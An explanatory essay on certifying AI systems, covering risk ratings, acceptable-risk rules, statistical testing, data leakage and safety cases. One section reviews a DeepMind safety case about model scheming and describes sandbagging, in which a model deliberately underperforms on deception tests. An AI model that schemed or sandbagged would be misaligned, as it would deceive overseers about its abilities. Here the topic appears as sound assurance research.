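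### Rate severity and exposure

Khlaaf adapts the ratings from a table in a US military standard. The table has four levels of severity, from minor (no long-term harm) to catastrophic (which includes death and permanent total disability), and five levels of frequency, from improbable to frequent. Such ratings help assessors decide which hazard to tackle first, but they are too coarse for a pass mark. The "occasional" frequency level, for example, covers everything from one in a thousand to one in ten. Khlaaf also warns that the likelihood of AI failures is hard to estimate. Engineers have records of how often a mechanical part breaks, whereas the design of a machine-learning model controls the learning process but doesn't determine what the model learns.

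Carmakers split likelihood into two factors, exposure and controllability. Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of vehicle electronics, they rate the severity of an injury (S0 to S3), people's exposure to the situation in which it could happen (E1 to E4), and how hard the situation is to control (C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a safety level. For ratings above zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, the highest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets the label "quality management" and no safety level.

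This scheme can hide a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, drivers may let go where they need to steer. The engineers rated this hazard S2 and C2 and labeled it "quality management", which by the arithmetic above requires an exposure of E2 or less. But the software can misjudge a road without any component malfunctioning. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from the limits of a working system, and it requires the maker to compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high and did not measure it, but their example shows a gap in the method. A certifier should not drop a hazard just because it has a low rating under one standard.

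### Three rules for acceptable risk

Ratings rank hazards, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the maker must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under "at least as good", often called by its French abbreviation GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than what it replaces. A similar rule, positive risk balance, permits new dangers if the overall risk is lower.

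Under a fixed ceiling, an authority sets a maximum rate of harm or failure in advance. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

The rules can lead to very different thresholds for the same application. Suppose a health service wants to screen 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 240 have more than mild retinopathy, roughly the share in the IDx-DR trial. Missed cases are the main danger, so the service must set a minimum sensitivity.

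| Rule | How the service applies it | Minimum sensitivity | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | At most 36 missed cases | 85% | 36 |
| At least as good | Eye specialists found 73% of cases in one study | 73% | 65 |
| At least as good | Eye specialists found 33% of cases in another study | 33% | 161 |
| ALARP | Raise sensitivity until the extra referrals cost too much | 92% | 19 |

The figures for specialists are from earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. The ALARP figure rests on three invented settings of a program:

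- sensitivity 85 per cent, specificity 92 per cent
- sensitivity 92 per cent, specificity 88 per cent
- sensitivity 96 per cent, specificity 70 per cent

Raising sensitivity from 85 to 92 per cent finds 17 more cases but sends 30 more people to an eye clinic unnecessarily, about two for each extra case. Raising it again to 96 per cent finds ten more cases but adds 137 unnecessary referrals, about 14 for each extra case. If the service considers 14 too many, it will stop at 92 per cent. A service with spare appointments might go further, particularly as people with diabetes should have their eyes examined every year anyway.

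The result of an "at least as good" rule depends heavily on what the system is compared with. Fewer than half of US patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If half attend, and specialists find 73 per cent of the cases among them, existing practice finds only about 37 per cent of all cases. A program that reached everybody could beat this even with very poor sensitivity. It would help people who would never have seen a specialist, but leave those who would have seen one worse off.

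A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, but how strict it is depends on prevalence. If only 120 of the 1,000 people had the disease, a limit of 36 missed cases would allow a sensitivity of 70 per cent. Under ALARP, the requirement changes with what is technically possible, but two honest assessors may disagree about what costs too much. An authority can also combine the rules, for example by setting a ceiling and requiring the maker to apply ALARP below it.

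### From a tolerable risk to a number

A minimum performance requirement has to be something that a test can measure, so the certifier converts the tolerable rate of harm into an error rate. Take the face-recognition terminal on the hospital's drug storeroom. Suppose the hospital expects strangers to try the door 50 times a year and will tolerate one unauthorised entry in ten years:

maximum false acceptance rate = tolerated entries ÷ expected attempts = 1 ÷ 500

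With badges, a false match rate of one in 500 is enough, even if every stranger has a stolen badge. Without badges, each attempt involves 400 comparisons, so the rate must be no higher than about one in 200,000. The hospital also needs a limit on false refusals. Each requirement should state the measure, the limit, the cases it applies to, and how confident the certifier must be after testing that the system meets it.

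Some criteria can't sensibly be measured with a number. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of user controllability, meaning that a person can intervene in time. A certifier can still make this pass-or-fail by stating beforehand who will judge it, on what evidence, and what would count as failure. For the storeroom, a pharmacist could watch several nurses who are new to the ward try to open the door by hand, using only the posted instructions, and fail the terminal if any of them needs help. Assessors can sometimes turn part of such a judgement into a number. To show that its operator training was good enough, the maker of IDx-DR set a target for previously untrained operators to get four usable photographs from at least 80 per cent of patients.

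### The IDx-DR trial

The main criteria for IDx-DR were a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 82.5 per cent, which the company discussed with the FDA beforehand. Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Part-way through, the researchers sought out people with high blood sugar to include enough cases, and corrected the specificity for this.

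Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these without seeing the program's results. The company paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

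Of the 892 people who completed all procedures, 819 had both an expert grading and a result from the program.

| | Formal test: rule out a value below | Threshold | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial's formal test was more lenient than the published thresholds suggest. The estimated sensitivity is above 85 per cent, but its interval extends below that. A certificate could truthfully state that the measured sensitivity was 87 per cent, or that the true sensitivity is very probably above 75 per cent, but not that the trial had shown a sensitivity of at least 85 per cent. The formal result is fairly robust, though. Even if the program had been wrong about all forty participants who had no expert grading, the sensitivity would have been 80.7 per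 cent and the specificity 89.8 per cent, which would still have passed the formal test.

The trial also shows why a threshold should come with conditions. An almost identical version of the program had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinics partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a more demanding reference standard. A requirement of 85 per cent would have been much easier to meet in the laboratory. The researchers found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, far too few to check a minimum requirement for that group.

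The reason for setting the line at 85 per cent is less clear. The decision summary attributes the thresholds to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements", so the practical size of the trial played a part. The FDA explained that it could tolerate some errors because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case, and because a false alarm leads to an examination that the patient should have anyway. These reasons are sensible, but they would support a threshold of 80 or 90 per cent about as well.

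The authorisation went through the De Novo route, for new types of device without a suitable predecessor, and it created a regulation for "retinal diagnostic software devices". Later devices of this type must meet its "special controls", which require:

- software documentation that starts from a comprehensive hazard analysis and covers cybersecurity and the effect of the camera
- clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals for every performance figure and data on how results vary with the user and the camera
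- a training programme, and a test of how it affects users' performance
- a protocol that describes how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- labelling that reports the results and warns against using the device to screen for other diseases

The special controls don't include a minimum sensitivity or specificity. A later maker can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. In practice this is close to the "at least as good" rule, with an earlier device as the comparison. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, AEYE-DS passed this test in November 2022 under the same regulation. A new camera can require new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another trial that the maker of IDx-DR ran in 2023 for a version with a handheld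 camera.

### Separate the choice of limit from the test

The company and the FDA settled the thresholds for IDx-DR while discussing the design of one trial. Levy and Perl would divide the work between a public authority and engineers. The authority would first set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input conditions, ε, within which the system must meet it. Engineers would then test whether an upper bound on the failure rate is below δ. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. No calculation can produce the right number, so they want the authority to state and justify it publicly, and they want people affected by the system to be able to contest it.

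The authority can also divide a ceiling among several conditions. In Levy and Perl's example of automatic emergency braking, the conditions are glare, a scratched lens and ordinary sensor noise. Each has a weight ωᵢ for how often it occurs, and a failure probability P(failure | εᵢ):

ω₁ P(failure | ε₁) + ω₂ P(failure | ε₂) + ω₃ P(failure | ε₃) ≤ δ

Suppose a system may fail at most once in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. Glare affects 5 per cent of encounters, so a limit of 10 failures per 100,000 encounters with glare adds at most 0.5 to the total. A scratched lens affects 1 per cent, so a limit of 20 per 100,000 of those encounters adds at most 0.2. That leaves 0.3 for sensor noise, which is always present. Engineers then have a limit for each condition and can see from a failed test which one needs attention.

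The division of labour is attractive, because engineers have no special authority to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. A limit that is already public is also harder to relax quietly after a bad test. Levy and Perl's test is less convincing. It starts from images that the system classifies correctly and measures how often small disturbances change the answer, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the system misses in an undisturbed image. They also borrow aviation's ceiling of one failure in a billion hours, but the test measures failures per disturbed image. Even if the units matched, reducing the margin of error to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence would take more than two quintillion independent samples under the formula they use. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a badly chosen ε could produce a certificate for the wrong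 thing. An authority could adopt their first stage and use a different test.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

A limit on the overall error rate does not protect any particular group, so many applications also need fairness criteria. Schweighofer and colleagues describe three common ones. Statistical parity requires the system to give the favourable answer equally often in each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among the people who deserve that answer, which for a screening program means equal sensitivity. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates.

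In general, a system cannot satisfy all of these at once. If a share p of a group has a disease, the share whom a screening program refers is

referral rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have retinopathy, and that the program has a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent in both. It satisfies equalised odds, but it refers 33 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second. To equalise the referral rates, the program would have to miss more disease in the first group or refer more healthy people in the second. Referrals are correct 79 per cent of the time in the first group and 49 per cent in the second. The dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica over COMPAS arose from this conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions.

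The choice of fairness criterion should depend on how an error would harm the person concerned. In eye screening, equal sensitivity matters most because someone whose disease is missed can lose their sight. Equal referral rates would be the wrong target if one group has more disease. In hiring, the record of who was a "good" candidate may itself reflect past discrimination. A system could be equally accurate for men and women by that record and still repeat the discrimination, so comparing selection rates is a useful check. Removing sex or race from the inputs is not enough, since a model can often infer them from other data.

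Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to choose the measure and its limit before testing, justify any technique they use to meet the limit, and document the results. Otherwise a developer could try several measures and report only one that the system happened to pass. Making a system fairer may reduce its accuracy, and the risk assessment has to include a limit on how much loss is acceptable. A limit on the gap between groups needs to be paired with a minimum level of performance for each group, because a developer could otherwise close the gap by making the system worse for the group it serves better.

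### General or sector-specific standards

If every application needs its own thresholds, it is unclear what a general standard for AI can contribute. European standards bodies face this question as they write the technical detail for the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no measure or limit. Robustness means that a system's performance holds up when its inputs change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word means little until someone has specified which aspect of performance must remain stable and against which changes. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

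Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of similar image-recognition networks. One network was built to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack on the images. The other was built to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own standards, in addition to the general ones, listing the disturbances that matter there. They also propose a repository of recommended tests that the standards bodies could update quickly.

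The comparison also supports the case for a general standard. An attacker could alter an X-ray as well as a tissue slide, and the kidney-cancer developers trained and tested on images from different sources, so they too faced a change of data. The two studies show that researchers chose different tests, but they don't show that each application needed only the test it got. A general standard that made every developer consider both dangers might have improved both studies.

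The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. This approach is easier to maintain and lets laboratories use the same methods across industries. But the centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can be both that general and that prescriptive.

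Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose a workable division in which general standards specify the process, the types of test and the form of the evidence, and sector profiles add the numerical limits. For example, a general standard might describe how to test whether a system copes with unfamiliar inputs. A clinical profile would then set the minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated levels of prevalence, and a railway profile would set different limits for the same tests. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in moderating online content would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, which seems a decisive objection to a single threshold for all sectors. A weakness of their scheme is that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume that the other is checking a particular risk.

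Sector rules do not always set a threshold, however. Even the FDA's regulation for retinal software, which covers a single type of product, leaves the minimum sensitivity to be decided for each device. A certifier without a prescribed threshold should record the one it chose, the rule for acceptable risk behind it, and the name of the person who approved it.

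## Test the system and argue from the results

A certifier with a minimum performance requirement must also decide how much testing is enough to show that a system meets it. If a system gets 94 of 100 test cases right, its true accuracy may be 94 per cent, or it may be 89 per cent and the test cases happened to be easy.

### The binomial test

Schweighofer and colleagues use a standard hypothesis test. The certifier starts by assuming that the system's true performance does not exceed the requirement (the null hypothesis), and rejects this assumption only if such a system would be very unlikely to produce the test results. Before the test, the certifier sets a significance level, the largest acceptable chance of passing a system that should fail. The usual level is 5 per cent, but the certifier can choose a stricter one for a critical requirement.

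In their example, the requirement is an accuracy of 90 per cent, and the system gets 94 per cent of the test cases right. If the cases are independent, a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent gets at least k of n cases right with probability

p = Σ C(n, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This probability is the p-value. The system passes if the p-value is below the significance level.

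| Test cases | Right answers | Lower 95 per cent confidence bound | p-value | Result at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 88.5% | 0.117 | Fails |
| 200 | 188 | 90.4% | 0.032 | Passes |

A system that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 94 or more out of 100 in almost 12 per cent of tests, which is too often to rule out luck. To pass a test of 100 cases, a system needs at least 96 right answers.

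A failed test doesn't show that the system is inadequate. A system with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would pass a test of 100 cases only 28 per cent of the time, and a test of 200 cases 58 per cent of the time. It would need about 300 cases for an 80 per cent chance of passing. The developer therefore bears the risk that an adequate system will fail a small test. This seems right, because the alternative is for the people whom a bad system would harm to bear the risk that it passes.

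Only cases to which the requirement applies count towards the total. To test sensitivity on 200 cancers in a screening population like MASAI's, a tester would have to follow some 25,000 women. Even a system that makes no mistakes must be tested on at least 29 cases to show an accuracy above 90 per cent, because 0.9^28 is still above 0.05. A test that includes only 12 people from some group therefore cannot show that the system meets such a requirement for them.

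The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the application domain. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) want testers to draw them after the developer has finished training the model, so that neither the model nor its engineers can have learned from them. They reject fixed test sets for certification, however carefully compiled. Once certification depends on a data set, developers have a commercial reason to learn what is in it, and nobody can rule out that some of this knowledge gets into the training.

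Doms works for TÜV Austria, which carries out such tests, but the argument about fixed test sets is sound regardless. Fresh samples are expensive, however, especially in medicine, where experts have to label every new case. Two systems are also harder to compare when they were tested on different samples. Nessler and colleagues let testers economize, for example by drawing cases from critical regions more often than they occur and adjusting the performance measure to match, provided the testers can justify this mathematically for the application.

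### Several requirements at once

Most certificates involve several requirements, such as a sensitivity, a specificity and a minimum for each group of patients. Every test at the 5 per cent level brings its own chance of a false pass. If a system falls just short of ten requirements and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of them by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

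The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten requirements, each test uses a level of 0.5 per cent, and the chance of any false pass stays below 5 per cent. If the certifier in the earlier example had tested one more requirement on the same data, the level would have been 2.5 per cent, and 188 right answers out of 200 would no longer have been enough; the system would have needed 189. When there are many requirements, the correction is so strict that good systems often fail, and Schweighofer and colleagues point to more refined methods for such cases.

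How much the correction matters depends on how the certifier uses the results. If the certificate lists each requirement that the system passed, then without the correction some certificates will list requirements that the system doesn't meet. But if a system must pass every test to get a certificate, one that falls short on a requirement can get a certificate only by passing that requirement's test by chance, so the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 5 per cent even without the correction. That chance rises if the developer may try again with a slightly changed version, so certifiers should count attempts as well as requirements.

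### Faults that auditors find

If information about the test cases has reached the model, a low p-value is no evidence that the model works, and a larger test of the same kind only makes the wrong answer look more certain. This fault is a form of data leakage, which occurs whenever a model has information during development that it won't have in use.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector that Rajpurkar and colleagues presented in 2017. The data set contained 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. At first, the developers divided the images at random, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation, so many patients had images in both parts. If a patient had four X-rays and one was in the validation data, the chance that at least one of the others was in the training data was over 99 per cent. The model learned to recognise features of individual patients,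 which helped it predict their diagnoses. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, the measured performance fell.

The source of the data can also reveal the answer. Suppose the recordings of one bird species come from a website that compresses its audio files, and those of another species come from a website that doesn't. A model may then learn to tell the file formats apart, do very well on the test, and fail when all the recordings come from the same microphone.

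| Fault | How it arises | How an auditor can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | The same case, or a near-copy, is in both the training and the test data | A search finds matching pairs, and the score falls without them |
| Shared patients or machines | The developer divides the data by image | The score falls when all images of one patient or machine stay together |
| Answer among the inputs | One input records something that happens only after the outcome | A model with that single input is almost perfect |
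| Preparation before the split | The developer selects inputs or calculates averages on the whole data set | The code for these steps runs before the code that sets the test data aside |
| Information from the future | A random split puts later records in the training data and earlier ones in the test | The dates of the two sets overlap |
| Unrepresentative sample | The developer tests the cases that were easiest to get | Sites, equipment or groups differ from those in the sampling rule |
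| Too few cases | The developer fixes the size of the test by budget or habit | The confidence interval extends below the requirement |

Some kinds of leakage are subtle enough to escape all of these checks. Schweighofer and colleagues advise auditors to be suspicious of any result that looks too good to be true.

People may also disagree about whether a sample is representative, since two careful readers can interpret the description of an application domain differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and ask how an "average informed user" would understand the description. A certifier could try this out by giving the description to several people who know the field and asking each which cases they would collect. If their answers differ a lot, the developer should rewrite the description before anyone pays for a test.

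Auditors also found that some developers looked mainly at cases where the model behaved as they expected. Others had evidence that the model was systematically weak in unusual cases but ignored it because the overall score was high enough.

### The limit on rare failures

Testing can show a moderate error rate fairly cheaply, but the cost rises quickly as the tolerable rate falls. Suppose a system must fail in less than a share p of cases, and it gets through n independent cases without a failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly p would do this with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

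n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. The system also has to be considerably better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. For an 80 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure, its true failure rate can be no higher than about one in 134,000.

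The terminal on the hospital's drug storeroom may accept at most one in 500 strangers who present a stolen badge, so its test needs about 1,500 attempts without a false acceptance. Each attempt should come from a different person, since repeated attempts by one person are far from independent. A hospital might just manage that, perhaps by sharing the testing with other buyers of the same terminal.

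The numbers are much larger for fatal road accidents. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet's death rate really was 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

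Driverless fleets have since grown much faster than this example assumed. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent less frequent. Waymo could demonstrate differences this large with far fewer miles than a 20 per cent improvement would have required.

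This is strong evidence that the fleet causes less harm than average human driving in those cities, but it doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock. They argued that nobody could show this by test driving before selling the cars or carrying passengers, and Waymo drove most of its miles as a ride-hailing service. The evidence on deaths alone is still thin. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would have just missed the 95 per cent standard.

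Waymo's results for individual cities show how much a perfect record's value as evidence depends on the number of miles driven. In three cities, the company counted no crashes with serious or fatal injuries. For each city, dividing 3 by the number of miles gives the highest rate of such crashes that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest compatible rate, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
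|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The records in Los Angeles and Austin show a rate below the human benchmark. The Atlanta record doesn't establish this, because a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have matched it by chance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and other researchers can download the data. The benchmark adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day. It covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. None of the cities has much snow. When Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the crash's severity as unknown, so a count of zero may later rise. The total covers years of driving, so it is stronger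 evidence about the fleet's history than about its latest software.

### What can supplement testing

At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's total comes to about 11 million hours. By the rule above, a test would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system met aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a weaker standard and still arrive at about 115,000 years of testing. They say that if a tester knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 per cent.

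Aircraft makers get round this problem by also examining a system's design and construction until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that someone who is 95 per cent confident of this beforehand, and then sees n hours without a failure, can expect about 10n more without one. A maker who needs 100,000 safe hours from a small fleet in its first year would then have to test for only 10,000 hours. That year's experience supports a longer prediction for a larger fleet, and so on.

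Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, objects that this exposes the earliest users to the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but consider it acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers the estimated risk. Koopman accepts the method when there is good reason for the initial confidence, but not when the maker has only tests and accumulated experience.

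For machine learning, that initial confidence is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently understand the inner workings of a trained model well enough. They prefer to put a simpler, conventionally engineered "guard" around the model, which checks its behaviour while it runs and steps in when necessary. The certifier can then rely on the guard for the highest levels of safety and needs to show only a modest failure rate for the model. But many guards also need machine learning, for example to recognise other vehicles. The certifier also can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because the same fog may cause both the model and its guard to fail.

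### How a safety case works

Test results, design reviews and guards are different kinds of evidence, and someone has to explain why together they justify using the system. A safety case is that explanation in writing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy set of facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the evidence or smaller claims that support it.

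A short safety case for the storeroom terminal might look like this:

- Main claim: strangers will get into the drug storeroom no more than once in ten years on average.
- Claim A: strangers try the door at most 50 times a year. The evidence is last year's door log.
- Claim B: the terminal accepts at most one stranger in 500. The evidence is a test with 1,500 strangers, none of whom got in.
- Claim C: nobody can get in unless the terminal accepts them. The evidence is an inspection of the lock and the door frame.
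- Argument: A and B allow at most 50 × 1/500 = 0.1 entries a year, and C rules out any others.

At each step, the main claim should follow necessarily from the smaller ones. The next task is to look for defeaters, or reasons why part of the case could be wrong. Claim C has an obvious one, because a nurse may hold the door open for somebody. The hospital might add an alarm that sounds when the door stays open, or it could accept the risk and record who accepted it. Claim B has a less obvious defeater. If the 1,500 strangers were volunteers who looked straight at the camera, the test shows little about a thief who has chosen the badge of someone they resemble.

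Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe this gap as the step "from something measured to something useful". The test showed that 1,500 volunteers failed to open the door. Applying that result to future strangers at this door requires a further argument that the volunteers were a fair sample. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to be deductive, and want the people making it to continue until they cannot think of any new information that would change the conclusion.

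It is doubtful whether a safety case for a modern AI system can meet that standard. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. For some tasks there is no agreed right answer, so the developer can argue only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. The supplier of an underlying model may also change it without telling the company whose product uses it. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety cases for AI must include statistical and comparative reasoning as well as deduction. The two approaches are partly compatible. In the storeroom example, the arithmetic is deductive even though the evidence for claim B is statistical, and setting it out this way shows where the uncertainty enters.

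### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have the necessary abilities.

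*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating its argument unusually clearly, but found that it lacked several things a decision-maker would need.

The safety case didn't make clear whether "AI model" meant only the trained model or also the software around it, such as its memory, tools and the program that lets it carry out a series of actions. DeepMind had tested little more than the model itself, but a deployed system might gain awareness of its situation from stored notes and documents, even if the model alone had shown little of it. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. It also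 gave no threshold for "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The published case also did not link the tests to particular safety requirements or state how statistically certain the results had to be. It set no target for reducing the risk and did not estimate the risk that remained. Readers therefore could not tell whether the evidence was sufficient, however good the individual tests were. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use.

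DeepMind was also vague about when its conclusion would stop applying. It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable condition that would invalidate it. This matters because the company was presumably trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, such as planning and awareness of its circumstances, which also make a model more useful to customers.

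The reviewers also disputed the reasoning behind the case. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeds it, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The CrowdStrike update had wide access and got past the ordinary checks without any stealth, and a harmful change by a model might do the same.

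These criticisms are limited because the reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, so some of the missing documents may exist. They also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They regard the gaps as typical of the field. A certifier can still use their findings as a checklist, since a safety case that lacks a defined system, a confidence target or an end date cannot support a certificate.

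### Confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that their authors set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this. A developer also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. A long document with a neat diagram may then persuade everyone, including its authors, that the system is safe without making anyone safer. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards of assurance.

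Their reply is to make doubt part of the method. Authors record every defeater and keep it in the file after they have answered it, so that a later reader with the same doubt can check the answer. Someone also writes a counter-case, which argues as strongly as possible that the system is unsafe. For each piece of evidence, the authors ask how likely it would be if the claim were false as well as if it were true:

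strength of evidence = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the storeroom terminal accepts either one stranger in 5,000, which would be fine, or one in 500. The chance that 1,500 strangers all fail to get in is 74 per cent with the better terminal and 5 per cent with the worse one, so this result is about 15 times as likely with the better terminal. If only 50 strangers had tried and all had failed, a developer could still have reported that the terminal "stopped every intruder", but the chances would have been 99 and 90 per cent, so the result would barely have helped to distinguish the two terminals.

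The same question exposes a weakness in tests of scheming. A model that could deceive its developers might deliberately do badly in a test of deception, which researchers call sandbagging. Because a dangerous model might also produce poor results, those results are weaker evidence that the model is safe. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for giving no proof that its model had not sandbagged. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this completely, but a developer could at least present evidence about whether it had happened.

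The DeepMind review is only modest evidence that this reply works. Bloomfield helped to develop the method that the reviewers used, and no second team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers report that many of their concerns had already come up when they first read the case individually, and that the more experienced members had found more of them. They also tried weighing the evidence formally, which they found valuable as a discipline, but the outputs were not directly useful. They gave no numerical estimates because these would have been too subjective. Expertise and distance from the developer may therefore have mattered as much as the method.

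They also recommend that reviewers write down the hazards they can think of, and the parts of the case they consider weakest, before reading the developer's own list. This takes little effort and does not depend on any particular method. Reviewers who read the list first are likely to spend their time checking doubts the developer has already answered.

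## Choose who certifies and what the certificate does in law

Even a well-argued safety case needs someone to accept it and be accountable for that decision. That could be the system's maker, a third party the maker pays, a public agency, or a private regulator licensed by the government.

| Certifier | Competence | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows the system best, but can overlook hazards it never considered | None | Fast, with no queue | Staff time |
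| Paid third party | Varies, so buyers should check its accreditation | No stake in the product, but the maker chooses and pays it | Depends on how many qualified bodies exist | A fee, which the maker passes on to buyers |
| Public agency | Can demand secret information and compare many applicants, but struggles to hire AI specialists | Doesn't need the maker's business, but is open to lobbying | Slow when short of staff | Taxes or application fees |
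| Licensed private regulator | Can pay specialists and develop its own tests | The maker chooses it, but the government can revoke its licence | Has a commercial reason to be quick | A fee, plus taxes for supervising the regulators |

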